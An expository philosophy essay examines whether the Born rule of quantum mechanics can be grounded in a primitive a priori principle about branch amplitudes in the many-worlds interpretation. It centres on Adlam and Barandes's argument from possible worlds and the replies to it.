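# The argument that the Born rule cannot be derived from a priori principles about wave-function amplitudes

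## What are the Born rule, the many-worlds interpretation and an a priori principle?

Quantum mechanics, the physical theory of atoms, light and ordinary matter, centers on a mathematical object called the wave function. The wave function changes over time by a deterministic law, yet physicists use the theory largely to calculate probabilities, such as how likely a detector is to click. They calculate these probabilities from the wave function using the Born rule, which Max Born proposed in 1926. In the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in the mid-1950s, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own part of reality, so it is unclear what the probabilities are probabilities of. One possible answer is that rationality simply requires a person to expect each result to the degree that the Born rule prescribes. In *Against Many Worlds*, the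 philosophers of physics Adlam and Barandes (2026) object that such a principle makes sense only in a universe with a branching wave function, whereas an a priori principle, which holds independently of experience, ought to be far more general.

### One measurement with two results

Take a single atom and a device that can give only two readings, "up" and "down". (Physicists do this with spin, a property loosely like rotation, but nothing below depends on which property it is.) Before the measurement, suppose the atom's wave function has one component for each result:

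√(2/3) (atom up) + √(1/3) (atom down)

The numbers in front are the amplitudes. An amplitude is generally a complex number, which one can picture as an arrow with a direction and a length, called the modulus. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result equals the squared modulus of its amplitude, so here "up" has probability 2/3 and "down" has probability 1/3. An experimenter who prepares 900 atoms in this way should expect roughly 600 readings of "up". More complicated preparations require a more general formula, but only the squares matter here. Adlam and Barandes note that experiments confirm the rule's probabilities and their consequences, in some cases to 13 decimal places, and that quantum theory would lose much of its empirical content without the rule.

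Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can cancel. Suppose an atom can reach a detector by two routes, with amplitude 1/2 for each. If either route is blocked, the probability of detection is 1/4. With both routes open, one adds the amplitudes before squaring, which gives (1/2 + 1/2)² = 1, twice the sum of the two separate probabilities. If one amplitude has the opposite sign, the probability is (1/2 − 1/2)² = 0. Physicists call this interference. The philosopher Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, uses interference to argue against the simplest reading of the wave function, on which the atom takes one route and the wave function just records our ignorance of which. If that were right, the probabilities for the two routes would add to 1/2 in both cases, instead of giving 1 or 0.

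Wallace also argues that the wave function represents something physical, and that no rival to many worlds yet reproduces the full range of quantum predictions. Many people disagree. The dispute about the Born rule is over whether defenders of many worlds are entitled to the rule's probabilities, even if we grant that the many worlds exist.

### How both results come to occur

A quantum system that nothing disturbs evolves deterministically, i.e. its state at one time fixes its state at every later time. Now treat the measuring device as one more quantum system, since it too consists of atoms. If it is any good, it behaves like this:

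(atom up, device ready) → (atom up, device reads "up")

(atom down, device ready) → (atom down, device reads "down")

The law of evolution has one further feature, linearity. A sum of states evolves into the sum of what each would have become by itself, and the amplitudes stay as they were. That settles what happens to the atom in the example:

√(2/3) (atom up, device ready) + √(1/3) (atom down, device ready)

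→ √(2/3) (atom up, device reads "up") + √(1/3) (atom down, device reads "down")

Nothing in the law removes either term. If an observer, Alice, looks at the device, the same reasoning applies to her, because her eyes and brain are physical systems too. One term then contains an Alice who sees "up", the other contains an Alice who sees "down", and neither contains an Alice who sees a blur. Wallace makes the same point with Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a quantum event kills or spares a cat. He argues that an onlooker ends up in two ordinary states at once, one of seeing the cat alive and one of seeing it dead, and never sees an indefinite cat.

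Many textbooks add a rule called collapse, under which a measurement makes the wave function jump at random to one of the two terms, with probability 2/3 for the first and 1/3 for the second. In that version of the theory, the Born rule is part of the physics, and only one result occurs. Everett objected that observers and devices are physical systems like any others, so if the deterministic law governs them too, no random jump can ever happen (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Quantum Mechanics* is a good guide to this objection). He therefore dropped the collapse rule and kept everything else, which removed the only part of the theory that involved probability.

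In principle the two terms could still interfere, as the two routes did. In practice, light and air molecules bounce off the device in ways that depend on its reading, so an enormous number of particles soon carry a trace of the result. This process is called decoherence. To restore the interference, someone would have to bring all of those particles back into step. Blackshaw and Franklin (2026) stress in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* that decoherence needs no new physics, because it follows from the ordinary deterministic law. After decoherence, each term evolves almost exactly as it would if the other did not exist.

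The universal wave function is the wave function of the whole universe. A branch is a component of it that has separated from the rest in this way and contains its own definite records. A branch's weight is the squared modulus of its amplitude. Speaking of one "up" branch and one "down" branch is a simplification, because the number of branches depends on how finely one describes the situation. Wallace remarks that a description with 100 branches may turn into one with 10,000 at a smaller scale. This is one reason why Everettians, the defenders of Everett's view, do not get probabilities by counting branches. Whatever the number of branches, those in which the device reads "up" have a total weight of 2/3, and those in which it reads "down" have a total weight of 1/3. Some critics deny that patterns in a wave function could amount to a world of tables and people. Adlam and Barandes set that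 objection aside because their case against the probabilities does not need it.

### Two problems about probability

Defenders of the many-worlds interpretation admit that the Born rule is hard to derive. In *Why Probability in Quantum Mechanics is Given by the Wave Function Squared*, Carroll calls it the trickiest thing to extract from the formalism. Blackshaw and Franklin, following Wallace, divide the difficulty into the incoherence problem and the quantitative problem.

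The incoherence problem concerns what a probability could be about when everything happens. Suppose Alice is about to make her measurement and knows the whole story, both the wave function and the law by which it evolves. What could she be two-thirds sure of? Determinism by itself isn't the obstacle. A tossed coin may obey deterministic laws, and the person who tosses it can still sensibly give heads a probability of 1/2, because she does not know the exact speed and spin that settle the matter. Alice lacks no such fact. Lev Vaidman, writing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), concludes that it is senseless for someone in her position to ask how probable it is that she will get one result instead of the other. She has a successor who gets "up" and a successor who gets "down". If anything, she should be certain that "up" will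 occur and equally certain that "down" will. Those two certainties do not contradict each other, because on this theory the results no longer exclude one another. (Vaidman and others reply that uncertainty comes back after the measurement, when Alice has not yet looked and does not know which branch she is in.)

Even if somebody solved that, the quantitative problem of why the probability of "up" should be 2/3 would remain. One might instead assign 1/2 to each of the two results. Or one might raise each modulus to the fourth power instead of squaring it, which gives 4/9 and 1/9, and rescale so that the total is 1. "Up" then gets 4/5 and "down" gets 1/5. Physicists would reject both proposals because laboratory frequencies match the squares, but an Everettian cannot rely on the frequencies so easily. If Alice repeats the measurement on ten fresh atoms, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences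 of results, and for every one of them some branch contains an Alice who has recorded it. One of these Alices sees "down" ten times in a row and has good grounds for thinking the Born rule false. Her sequence has a weight of only (1/3)¹⁰, or about 0.000017, but that is a reason for dismissing her only if weight already measures how far one should expect to find oneself in her position, which is what needs an argument.

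### Why weights are not yet probabilities

Branch weights satisfy the standard axioms of probability, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, though this may not settle the matter. Under these axioms, no event has a negative probability, the set of all possibilities has probability 1, and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Branch weights are never negative, 2/3 and 1/3 add up to 1, and the weight of a group of branches is the sum of the weights of its members.

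Branch weights satisfy the three axioms of probability, but so do the mass fractions of a brass candlestick. If the candlestick contains 200 grams of copper and 100 grams of zinc, the fractions are 2/3 and 1/3, but it does not follow that anyone should be two-thirds confident of anything. Alan Hájek points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) that normalized mass, length, area and volume all satisfy the axioms, yet nobody takes them for probabilities, because they do not play the right role in our thinking. Among other things, a probability should bear on how often things happen, how confident a rational person is that they will, and what she decides to do. In theories with objective chances, a separate principle, David Lewis's Principal Principle, links chance to confidence. Branch weights also need some kind of link, and the axioms do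 not supply it.

Adlam and Barandes make the same point with a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red. The fraction of red marbles is 43%, but it becomes a probability only when somebody picks a marble from a well-mixed jar without regard to color. They also conclude that there can be no sensible probabilities where no process selects an outcome, and that many worlds is such a case because every branch always comes about. This stronger claim goes beyond the candlestick example and is open to doubt. A person who has never looked it up can reasonably be 10% confident that the thousandth decimal digit of pi is a 7, although no process ever selected that digit. But the pi case has a single right answer and somebody who does not know it, and before her measurement Alice seems to have no counterpart to that answer. So even someone who rejects the stronger claim must still explain what her confidence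 would be about.

The physics is deterministic, so it contains no chances that could fill this gap. Adding some would mean giving up the claim that many worlds is quantum mechanics with nothing added. Everettians have therefore looked to principles of rationality. These require no change to the physics, and they might still give us a reason to let branch weights guide belief and action, a reason we lack for the mass fractions of a candlestick.

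### What kind of principle would do it

A credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks it will probably not rain tomorrow might have a credence of 0.3 that it will. Two people with different evidence can reasonably have different credences about the same event. By contrast, philosophers usually think the physical probability that a radium atom will decay within a year does not depend on what anyone believes.

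A normative principle concerns what one ought to believe or do. "It is wrong to punish the innocent" is normative, while "People who are unjustly punished often become angry" is a description that one could check by observing them. Similarly, nobody ought to be more confident that it will rain and thunder tomorrow than that it will rain, no matter how many people make that mistake.

A claim is a priori if a person can be justified in believing it just by understanding it and thinking about it, without appeal to observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* illustrates the distinction with two claims about height. Thought alone can justify the claim that if one person is taller than a second, and the second is taller than a third, then the first is taller than the third. But it takes observation to find out that Kevin Durant is taller than LeBron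 James, and James taller than Steph Curry. A claim can be a priori even if we need experience to acquire its concepts, so a principle about amplitudes isn't disqualified merely because one must learn some physics to understand what an amplitude is. A priori justification also doesn't guarantee truth. Kant may well have had it for the belief that every event has a cause, which many physicists now reject.

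A possible world is a complete way things could have been. Christopher Menzel's examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* include battles won that might have been lost and children who might never have been conceived. The laws of nature can also differ between possible worlds. Some worlds contain only Newtonian particles, which have positions and velocities but no wave function and hence no amplitudes. Possible worlds are different from the branches of the many-worlds interpretation. If Everettians are right, all the branches exist together in the one actual universe, and a possible world is an alternative to that whole universe.

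The disputed principle, which one may call the amplitude principle, is that one ought to set one's credences equal to branch weights. Alice, for example, should have a credence of 2/3 in "up" and 1/3 in "down". The principle is normative, unlike a physical axiom such as Newton's second law, F = ma, which describes how bodies move and implies nothing about what anyone should believe. Under Vaidman's similar Probability Postulate, an observer should make her subjective probability for a result proportional to the total weight of all the worlds with that result. But Vaidman also offers arguments for this postulate, some of them from symmetry. The imagined defender of the version that Adlam and Barandes attack puts it forward as both a priori and primitive, meaning that no further principle or reason supports it. If Alice asks why her credence in "up" should be 2/3 and not 1/2, this defender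 can only repeat that it should be 2/3.

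## What is the argument against an a priori principle about amplitudes?

Adlam and Barandes arrive at the amplitude principle by elimination. They hold that a law, or anything that works like one, can enter a physical theory in only three ways. Physicists can postulate it, as they do with F = ma. They can deduce it from other things they accept, as they deduce Kepler's laws from Newton's mechanics and his law of gravitation. Or they can infer it by induction directly from past cases, as people do when they expect a dropped stone to fall because earlier stones fell. Adlam and Barandes argue that the Born rule cannot enter many-worlds quantum mechanics in any of these ways.

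The amplitude principle might look like a case of postulation, since its defender simply lays it down. But Adlam and Barandes count only descriptions of the physical world as postulates of a theory, and the principle is normative. They therefore treat it as an extra premise in a deduction. (They reject physical postulation and induction on separate grounds: the theory has no fundamental branches for a probability law to govern, and almost every pattern of results occurs in some branch.)

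### Why the physics alone is not enough

The argument is that an Everettian cannot deduce the Born rule from the wave function and its law of evolution alone. If a word appears in the conclusion of a valid deduction but in none of the premises, we can replace it with another word of the same kind and the deduction will still be valid. Suppose someone validly deduced "the probability of 'up' is 2/3" from premises that mention only wave functions, devices and branches. The same premises would then imply "the price of 'up' is 2/3", which is absurd. Defining probability as branch weight would avoid this problem, but then the conclusion would not tell an observer what to expect.

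Adlam and Barandes credit the general point to the philosopher of science John Norton. They compare deriving probabilities from premises that contain none to designing a perpetual motion machine, where a patient critic always finds the mistake. Norton himself, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, attacks a somewhat different target, proofs that every rational person's degrees of belief must obey the axioms of probability. He argues that these proofs must assume what they are supposed to establish, because the premises of a valid proof must be at least as strong as its conclusion.

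One of Norton's examples is the betting argument of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a person pays q dollars for a ticket that is worth one dollar if a certain claim is true and nothing if it is false. Ramsey and de Finetti assume that every claim has a fair price, at which the person would as willingly sell the ticket as buy it. They then show that if someone's fair prices violate the axioms of probability, a bookmaker can put together a set of bets on which that person loses whatever happens. Norton imagines many such bets on claims of the same kind, of which a fraction r turn out to be true. A buyer gains r − q per ticket on average and a seller gains q − r, so the two do equally well only if q = r. Fractions of a total automatically obey the axioms of probability. On Norton's view, then, anyone who grants that fair prices exist has already granted numbers that behave like probabilities.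 (One can question this reading of "fair", since a person may be indifferent between two sides of a bet that in fact favors one of them.)

Such proofs can still be useful. The premises of Pythagoras's theorem are also at least as strong as the theorem, and we learn something from the proof because the premises are easier to accept. For many worlds, it follows only that some premise has to bring in probability, credence or rational choice. Adlam and Barandes quote the physicist David Deutsch, who in 1999 described his result as deriving "a 'tends to' from a 'does'", but even he relied on assumptions about how a rational agent makes decisions.

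The quickest way to supply the missing premise is to assume the amplitude principle itself. The deduction then takes three lines:

- One ought to set one's credence in each result equal to the total weight of the branches in which it occurs.
- The branches in which Alice's device reads "up" have a total weight of 2/3.
- Therefore, Alice ought to have a credence of 2/3 in "up".

Nobody disputes that this deduction is valid, and the same three lines work for any other measurement. But the first premise restates the Born rule as a rule about belief, so the deduction won't persuade anyone who doubts the rule. The dispute is over whether an Everettian is entitled to assume that premise, and Adlam and Barandes give three reasons to think not.

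### The sceptic who declines

Suppose Alice's colleague Bob accepts all of the physics but has a credence of only 1/2 in "up". The defender of the primitive principle tells him that it ought to be 2/3, and Bob asks why. Adlam and Barandes observe that we generally hold beliefs for reasons or to achieve some goal, and that a primitive principle about credences gives Bob neither a reason nor a goal.

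In an ordinary case, we could warn Bob that if a coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and he keeps betting on it at even odds, he will probably lose money to anyone who knows better. In the many-worlds interpretation, the defender hasn't yet justified the word "probably", since there are also branches in which Bob bets at even odds for years and grows rich.

Perhaps the goal could be accuracy instead of money. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, gives a reason to doubt that this helps. Before we can say which credences are a good route to true beliefs for people who are uncertain which of several observers they are, we have to say for whom, and that choice already fixes the answer. A small calculation illustrates the problem. Let x be the credence in "up", and let the penalty for inaccuracy be the square of its distance from the truth, so that it is (1 − x)² in the "up" branch and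 x² in the "down" branch. If we average the penalties by branch weight, we get

(2/3)(1 − x)² + (1/3)x²,

which is smallest when x = 2/3. If we count Alice's two successors equally, we get

(1/2)(1 − x)² + (1/2)x²,

which is smallest when x = 1/2. Bob and the defender can each claim to be the more accurate, because each gets back the weighting that he put in.

Still, I don't think Bob's refusal settles much by itself, since justification has to end somewhere. Someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to draw the conclusion won't be moved by a further argument, but we don't infer that logic is optional. If the amplitude principle were as good a candidate for a basic principle as the rules of logic, Bob would be making a mistake. Adlam and Barandes might reply that logic is a special case. At the end of their paper they doubt that any a priori principle constrains credences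 unless someone specifies an epistemic goal and shows how those credences help to achieve it. But this doubt applies to primitive principles about credence in general. An objection to the amplitude principle in particular has to explain why it is unfit to be basic.

### Rival rules of belief

Suppose one scientist tells people to match their credences to the squares of the moduli, while another prefers the rescaled fourth powers, which give "up" 4/5 instead of 2/3. Both accept the same wave function and the same law of evolution. Adlam and Barandes object that if scientists could simply impose rules that refer to the details of a particular theory, nobody could test or criticize those rules, or judge one theory against another.

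Frequencies cannot easily settle the matter, since every sequence of results occurs in some branch. If Alice gets 600 readings of "up" from 900 atoms, the second scientist, who expected about 720, never denied that such branches exist or that they have the weight the first scientist assigns them. The two disagree only about what they should have expected. The defender may still count the 600 readings against the rule of fourth powers, but then the support for the squares comes from experience and not from thought alone.

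Adlam and Barandes go too far in suggesting that such rules are beyond criticism. Suppose that after Alice's measurement the "up" branch divides into two equal parts, because a stray photon in that branch goes either left or right. There are now three branches, each with a weight of 1/3. The rule of fourth powers gives each a credence of 1/3, so the total for "up" falls from 4/5 to 2/3, although the photon has nothing to do with Alice's reading. Under the rule of squares, the total stays at 2/3. This is a respectable reason to prefer the rule of squares, and it requires no experiment. But a defender who gives this reason no longer treats the amplitude principle as primitive, because the principle now rests on the further idea that irrelevant branching should not change what one expects. The objection therefore has force against someone who asserts the rule of squares without giving any reason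 for it.

### Worlds without amplitudes

The objection that bears most directly on whether the principle could be a priori concerns other possible worlds. Adlam and Barandes point out that an instruction to match one's credences to squared amplitudes would make no sense in most of them, because most contain no branching wave function. If there are any a priori principles about what to believe, they think, these should be much more general. One can set out the argument as follows:

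1. Basic a priori principles about belief apply across possible worlds of many different kinds, and one can state them without mentioning any particular kind of ontology (that is, any particular inventory of what exists).
2. One cannot state the primitive amplitude principle without mentioning the amplitudes of a branching wave function.
3. Only one narrow class of possible worlds contains a branching wave function, so in all the others the principle has nothing to apply to.
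4. Therefore, the primitive amplitude principle is not a basic a priori principle about belief.

The conclusion follows, so a defender has to reject one of the premises. The claim that branching worlds form a narrow class is hard to deny. It requires only that there are worlds of many other kinds, such as those that contain only Newtonian particles, so the argument doesn't depend on what "most" means when there are presumably infinitely many possible worlds. The claim that one cannot state the principle without mentioning amplitudes follows almost directly from calling it primitive. If one could replace the reference to amplitudes with something more general, there would be a more general principle behind this one, and this one would not be primitive.

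That leaves premise 1, which one may call the generality requirement, and the argument depends almost entirely on it. It concerns both where a principle applies and what it mentions. A defender of a principle about amplitudes can partly meet the requirement about where it applies by making the principle conditional: *if* your world has a branching wave function, set your credences equal to the branch weights. This makes sense even in a Newtonian world, where the condition isn't met, just as "if you have made a promise, keep it" makes sense to someone who has never made one. So it is too strong to say that such a principle "would make no sense" there. But the conditional version still mentions amplitudes, so the objection must be that a basic principle of reason shouldn't contain so specific a clause.

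In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam illustrates the intuition behind this with an imagined "Die Principle", which says that we should always treat the sides of a die as the equal possibilities. The principle gives definite answers, but adopting it a priori would be a mistake because some dice are weighted. The comparison is imperfect, since the Die Principle gives bad advice about some actual dice, whereas nobody has pointed to an Everettian world in which the amplitude principle gives bad advice without assuming a rival view of what good advice would be. But both principles refer to a particular sort of object. We expect sound advice about dice to follow from something more general, together with the facts about the dice, and it is natural to expect the same for amplitudes.

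Adlam and Barandes claim no more than this. They say only that the generality requirement "seems natural" for people who believe in a priori principles of this kind. They call the primitive amplitude principle "not very credible", which is weaker than the conclusion of the numbered argument.

### What the argument leaves open

The principle that one should be equally confident of two possibilities if they are alike in every relevant respect doesn't mention amplitudes, and people could follow it in a Newtonian world. If an Everettian could show that this principle, or another equally general one, combined with the facts about Alice's wave function, requires her to have a credence of 2/3 in "up", then the amplitude principle would be correct, but only as a consequence of the general principle and those facts. Similarly, the rule that doctors should not exceed a certain dose of paracetamol follows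 from the principle that they should avoid harming their patients and the fact that larger doses damage the liver. It is no objection to this rule that it would be useless in a world without livers, because the basic principle doesn't mention them.

Adlam and Barandes accept this. They conclude that any serious attempt to deduce the Born rule has to start from a more general principle, and they discuss two families of attempts, one based on rational choice and the other on symmetries. They reject both, but for different reasons. For example, they argue that symmetries should guide our credences only when they are symmetries of a process that selects the outcome, and that many worlds has no such process. This argument doesn't depend on possible worlds that lack a wave function.

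The argument from possible worlds therefore cannot refute Deutsch, Wallace or anyone else who offers a derivation from general principles. It serves to rule out a claim that an Everettian might make if all the derivations failed, which is that none was ever needed because matching credences to branch weights is just part of being rational. It is unclear how many Everettians would say this. Adlam and Barandes present the primitive principle as a first thing one might try, and they name nobody who holds it.

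### How the argument developed

Twelve years earlier, Adlam (2014) had criticized a close relative of the amplitude principle in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation*. Adlam asked whether experiments could give anyone in a many-worlds universe a reason to believe quantum mechanics. One way to make this possible would be to adopt what Adlam called the Quantum Principal Principle, which says that anyone who knows that the squared amplitude of a result is p must set their credence in that result to p. Lewis's original principle concerns objective chance, and Adlam held that the link between chance and credence is part of what we mean by chance. Amplitudes are different because we can completely describe their role in the physics without implying anything about what people should believe.

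Adlam concluded that the Quantum Principal Principle must be a substantive claim that depends on empirical facts. This step has a gap, because a principle that does not follow from the meaning of "amplitude" might still be a basic norm that we can know a priori, as some philosophers think we know that it is wrong to punish the innocent. The 2014 paper contains no argument against this option, but the 2026 appeal to possible worlds provides one.

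The 2026 objection to the amplitude principle is that it contains too much particular physics to be a priori. Adlam had raised a related but nearly opposite objection to a different principle in *Against Self-Location*. There she denied that it is an a priori principle of rationality to divide one's credence equally among observers whose experiences are exactly alike. One complaint was that norms of belief should at least be expressible in physical terms, which seems doubtful for a rule that gives one share of credence to each consciousness. The amplitude principle avoids this problem because a branch weight is clearly a physical quantity.

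Adlam's book *Saving Science from Quantum Mechanics* (2025) focuses on long runs of experiments. French (2026), in a review titled *Emily Adlam, Saving Science from Quantum Mechanics*, explains that Everettians need to assume that the frequencies we observe over a long enough run come reliably close to the probabilities of quantum mechanics. Adlam calls this the Everett statistical assumption. She considers justifying it through decision theory, principles about self-locating belief, or some objective physical fact such as the number of branches, and finds serious problems with each.

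According to Epstein (2025), in *Notes on "Saving Science from Quantum Mechanics", Adlam 2025*, Adlam also concedes in the book that many worlds would solve the measurement problem (the problem of why we see definite results) if one added an assumption such as that you should believe you are in a branch with a high squared amplitude. Adlam objects that the fundamental theory would then contain "ineliminable references to vague, agent-centric notions". In 2026, Adlam and Barandes repeat this complaint about proposals to write observers into the physical laws. They make the converse complaint about the primitive amplitude principle, which they say would write a piece of physics into the basic principles of rational belief.

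## Must a priori principles of rational belief apply across possible worlds?

If a defender makes the amplitude principle conditional on there being a branching wave function, the principle can hold in every possible world, although it has no application in most of them. Whether this meets the generality requirement depends on what Adlam and Barandes mean by saying that basic principles should "apply broadly across many possible worlds".

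### What it could mean for a principle to apply

If a principle applies in a world just by being true there, the conditional amplitude principle may well meet the generality requirement. It is vacuously true in worlds without amplitudes, so it is true everywhere if it is right about worlds with a branching wave function. The two sides already disagree about whether it is right about those worlds, so on this reading the generality requirement gives no new reason to reject the principle.

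Adlam and Barandes object that the amplitude principle would make no sense in most possible worlds. They seem to assume that a principle applies in a world only if somebody there is in the situation it covers. This is too strict a test for basic principles, because no principle about belief would then apply in a world without believers, and most possible worlds may have none.

The amplitude principle also applies in more cases than it seems to. A physicist in a Newtonian world might wrongly suspect that her world branches. To test her suspicion, she has to ask how strongly she should expect "up" *if* the many-worlds interpretation is true, and under the amplitude principle the answer is 2/3. We are in much the same position, since we can ask this without knowing whether the interpretation is true. So the principle bears on the conditional credences of anyone who takes the hypothesis seriously,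 whatever sort of world they live in.

That leaves the content of the principle, i.e. what one has to mention to state it. In *Cohen to the Rescue*, Pogge distinguishes the facts a moral principle refers to from the facts that must hold for it to apply. Making the amplitude principle conditional turns a fact that must hold for it to apply into a fact it refers to. Adlam and Barandes object to such references when they complain of "specific and ineliminable reference" to one kind of ontology, and their argument depends on reading the objection as one about content. The claim that few possible worlds contain amplitudes only supports this objection, by showing how special a thing the principle mentions.

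Even so, barring basic principles from mentioning features that only some possible worlds have would be too strong. "Do not torture creatures that can feel pain" is as good a candidate for a basic moral principle as any, and it mentions pain, which many possible worlds lack. The difference seems to be that someone who understands what pain is can see why it matters to how we treat a creature, whereas someone can understand how amplitudes evolve, combine and cancel without seeing why they should matter to what anyone believes. A more defensible version of the generality requirement is that a basic principle may single out a special feature only if understanding the feature is enough to see why it matters. Otherwise, something more general has to explain why it does.

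### Rival conditionals

Suppose the defender insists that anyone who thinks carefully about branching can just see that credences should match squared moduli. Other people can claim the same for conditionals that prescribe equal credence for every branch, or the rescaled fourth powers. There is no end to these rules, since one can make credence proportional to any power k of branch weight. For Alice's measurement, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, this gives

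credence in "up" = (2/3)ᵏ / [(2/3)ᵏ + (1/3)ᵏ] = 2ᵏ / (2ᵏ + 1).

Equal credence is the case k = 0, the amplitude principle is k = 1, the rule of fourth powers is k = 2, and k = 3 gives "up" a credence of 8/9. All of these rules are true by default in Newtonian worlds, and they all have instances in the same worlds. How widely a rule applies, in either sense, is therefore no reason to favor k = 1.

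The defender therefore needs some other reason to choose it. Of these rules, only k = 1 keeps the total credence in "up" fixed when a stray photon divides that branch. But a defender who relies on this fact no longer treats the amplitude principle as primitive.

The existence of rivals doesn't by itself show that a principle isn't basic, since every principle has them. Someone could propose that a conjunction is sometimes more probable than either of its parts, and we wouldn't conclude that the usual rule needs a deeper one to support it. A person can see that the proposal is wrong by thinking about rain and thunder, because every case of rain and thunder is a case of rain. Rivals are a greater problem here because thinking about k = 1 and k = 2 doesn't seem to reveal a similar mistake in either, and without further reasons, choosing between them looks like just picking a number.

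Adlam used the Die Principle to make a similar point about the rule of equal credence for observers whose experiences are exactly alike. The philosopher David Builes had defended this rule partly because it specifies which possibilities to treat as equal, whereas older principles of indifference leave this open. Adlam replied that the Die Principle is equally specific, and that being specific does not justify it. Someone could just as easily adopt a rule that treats "one" and "not one" as the equal possibilities, and so gives "one" a probability of 1/2.

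Adlam's other example is a needle dropped onto floorboards. Suppose the boards are as wide as the needle is long. If we treat all angles between the needle and the boards as equally likely, the probability that it lies across a crack is 2/π, or about 0.64. If instead we treat all distances the needle might extend across the boards as equally likely, the probability is 1/2. Both rules are easy to state in advance, but which one gives the right answer depends on how people drop the needle, and both are wrong if someone aims at the cracks.

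With dice and needles, then, we use facts about the process to choose between rules. The people who disagree about k already agree on all the facts about the wave function, so if anything is to settle their dispute a priori, it has to be a principle that tells them what to make of those facts. One can of course repair the Die Principle by restricting it to fair dice. But a fair die is one whose sides have equal chances, so the repaired version is just a special case of the rule that credence should follow known chance. (Whether that rule is itself too parochial to be a priori is a separate question.)

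Another reason to want basic principles of belief to be general is that people need them to find out what kind of world they live in. Suppose that, according to some theory, the universe contains every possible laboratory notebook with a million entries, and a different observer wrote each notebook. The theory alone gives nobody a reason to expect one sort of notebook over another. Someone could then add a supposedly primitive principle that observers in such a universe should be almost certain that their own notebooks agree with the predictions of quantum mechanics. The combination would fit our experiments as well as quantum mechanics does, but it would contain hardly any physics.

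Most people would call this cheating, and it illustrates Adlam and Barandes's concern that tailor-made rules of belief would leave no way to judge one theory against another. The amplitude principle is much less contrived than the notebook principle. It is simple, does not borrow its predictions from another theory, and refers to a quantity that already has a role in the physics. But anyone who defends the amplitude principle on these grounds is not just asserting it but appealing to general standards that the notebook principle fails.

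### Do principles that rest on facts need principles that do not?

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued for a similar conclusion about morality and justice in "Facts and Principles" (2003). His main target was John Rawls, who held that the basic principles of justice depend partly on general facts about people and society. Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, sets out Cohen's three premises, which are roughly these:

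- Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
- The explanation involves a more basic principle, which one could still accept while denying the fact.
- The series of such explanations soon comes to an end, in a principle that does not rest on any facts.

Kofman (2012), in *How Insensitive*, illustrates this with promises. Suppose someone thinks we should keep our promises because doing so enables other people to pursue their projects. This fact is a reason to keep promises only if we should help people pursue their projects. Perhaps we should help them because it shows respect for beings who can plan their lives, but then there must be a principle that such beings deserve respect. Cohen thought about five steps would be enough to reach the end of this chain of reasons in any actual case.

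One can ask in the same way why the existence of a branching wave function supports a credence of 2/3 in "up". Cohen anticipated the objection that such questions repeat the mistake of the tortoise in Lewis Carroll's dialogue, who accepts the premises of a valid argument but won't draw the conclusion until someone adds the rule of inference as another premise, and then keeps asking for further premises without end. In a passage that Bertram quotes, Cohen replies that he is asking why a fact is a reason for a principle, not why a conclusion follows from its premises, and that his series of questions is finite.

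However, Cohen's argument does not rule out the conditional amplitude principle. A person could accept that principle while denying that the universe has a wave function, so it does not rest on facts in Cohen's sense. *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009) calls the principle at the end of Cohen's series "fully general in that sense", meaning only that it is not conditional on factual assumptions. Such a principle may still refer to very particular circumstances, and Pogge thinks Cohen would probably accept basic principles that do.

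Kofman supplies what is missing, although he intends it as a criticism of Cohen. If someone believes a principle P because of a fact F, then saying "if F, then P" only restates their belief without explaining it. An explanation typically requires a more general principle. "Waste is wrong" explains why one should turn off the lights on leaving a room, while "if lights in empty rooms waste electricity, turn them off" merely repeats the advice. The conditional amplitude principle likewise explains nothing. Principles should be judged by whether they explain anything, rather than rejected for being conditional, because, as Kofman points out, even "Help the needy" is equivalent to "If someone is needy, you should help them".

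Kofman also warns against generalizing too far. If George ought to visit his mother in the hospital, the reasons are his relationship to her, her condition and his ability to make her feel better. A principle general enough to leave all of this out would be a platitude. The defender of the amplitude principle could say the same about belief. "Believe what your evidence supports" is general, but it does not favor k = 1 over k = 2, so perhaps all the useful content is in principles about amplitudes. This is a good reason to doubt that the most general principle is always the most basic one. But the details of George's case explain his duty, because anyone can see why a sick mother might want a visit from her son. The defender would also have to explain why squared moduli should determine credences.

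Rawls rejected the demand for moral principles that hold in all possible worlds. In a passage that Kofman quotes, Rawls likens this demand to asking what kind of world an omnipotent deity should create, and argues that the question of which principles to choose has no definite answer until natural laws and other constraints narrow the options. He may be right about justice, because the people who choose political institutions can rely on what economists and psychologists have already found out. But people use principles of rational belief to find such things out, so not all of those principles can depend on the results.

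### A priori truths that might have been false

Adlam and Barandes also object that the amplitude principle depends on contingent facts, facts that might have been otherwise. They might seem to assume that whatever we know a priori must be necessary, which Saul Kripke denied. Suppose people define a meter as the actual length of a certain stick at a certain time. They then know, without measuring the stick, that it is one meter long at that time if it exists. But the stick might have had a different length then, because someone might have heated it and made it longer.

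Chalmers discusses this example in *On the Deeply Contingent A Priori*, along with one from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Let "Julius" name whoever invented the zip. We know a priori that Julius invented the zip, if anyone did, although that person might have done other work instead. Evans regarded such truths as only superficially contingent. Whichever world turns out to be actual, "Julius" will refer to the inventor of the zip in that world, so we could never discover that the sentence is false.

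These examples are of little use to a defender of the amplitude principle. One could make the principle a priori in the same way, by defining "weight" as whatever quantity rational credences ought to follow, but then it would be an open question whether squared moduli are weights, which is the original dispute. The stick example does show that an a priori truth can mention something very particular. But that truth isn't basic, because it follows from the general point that if we introduce a word for whatever fits a description, then what the word refers to fits the description, provided that anything does.

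Chalmers's discussion of "I am here now" shows that a contingent truth need not be parochial. The sentence is contingent, since the speaker might have been elsewhere, but people in any world could know it a priori on the same grounds.

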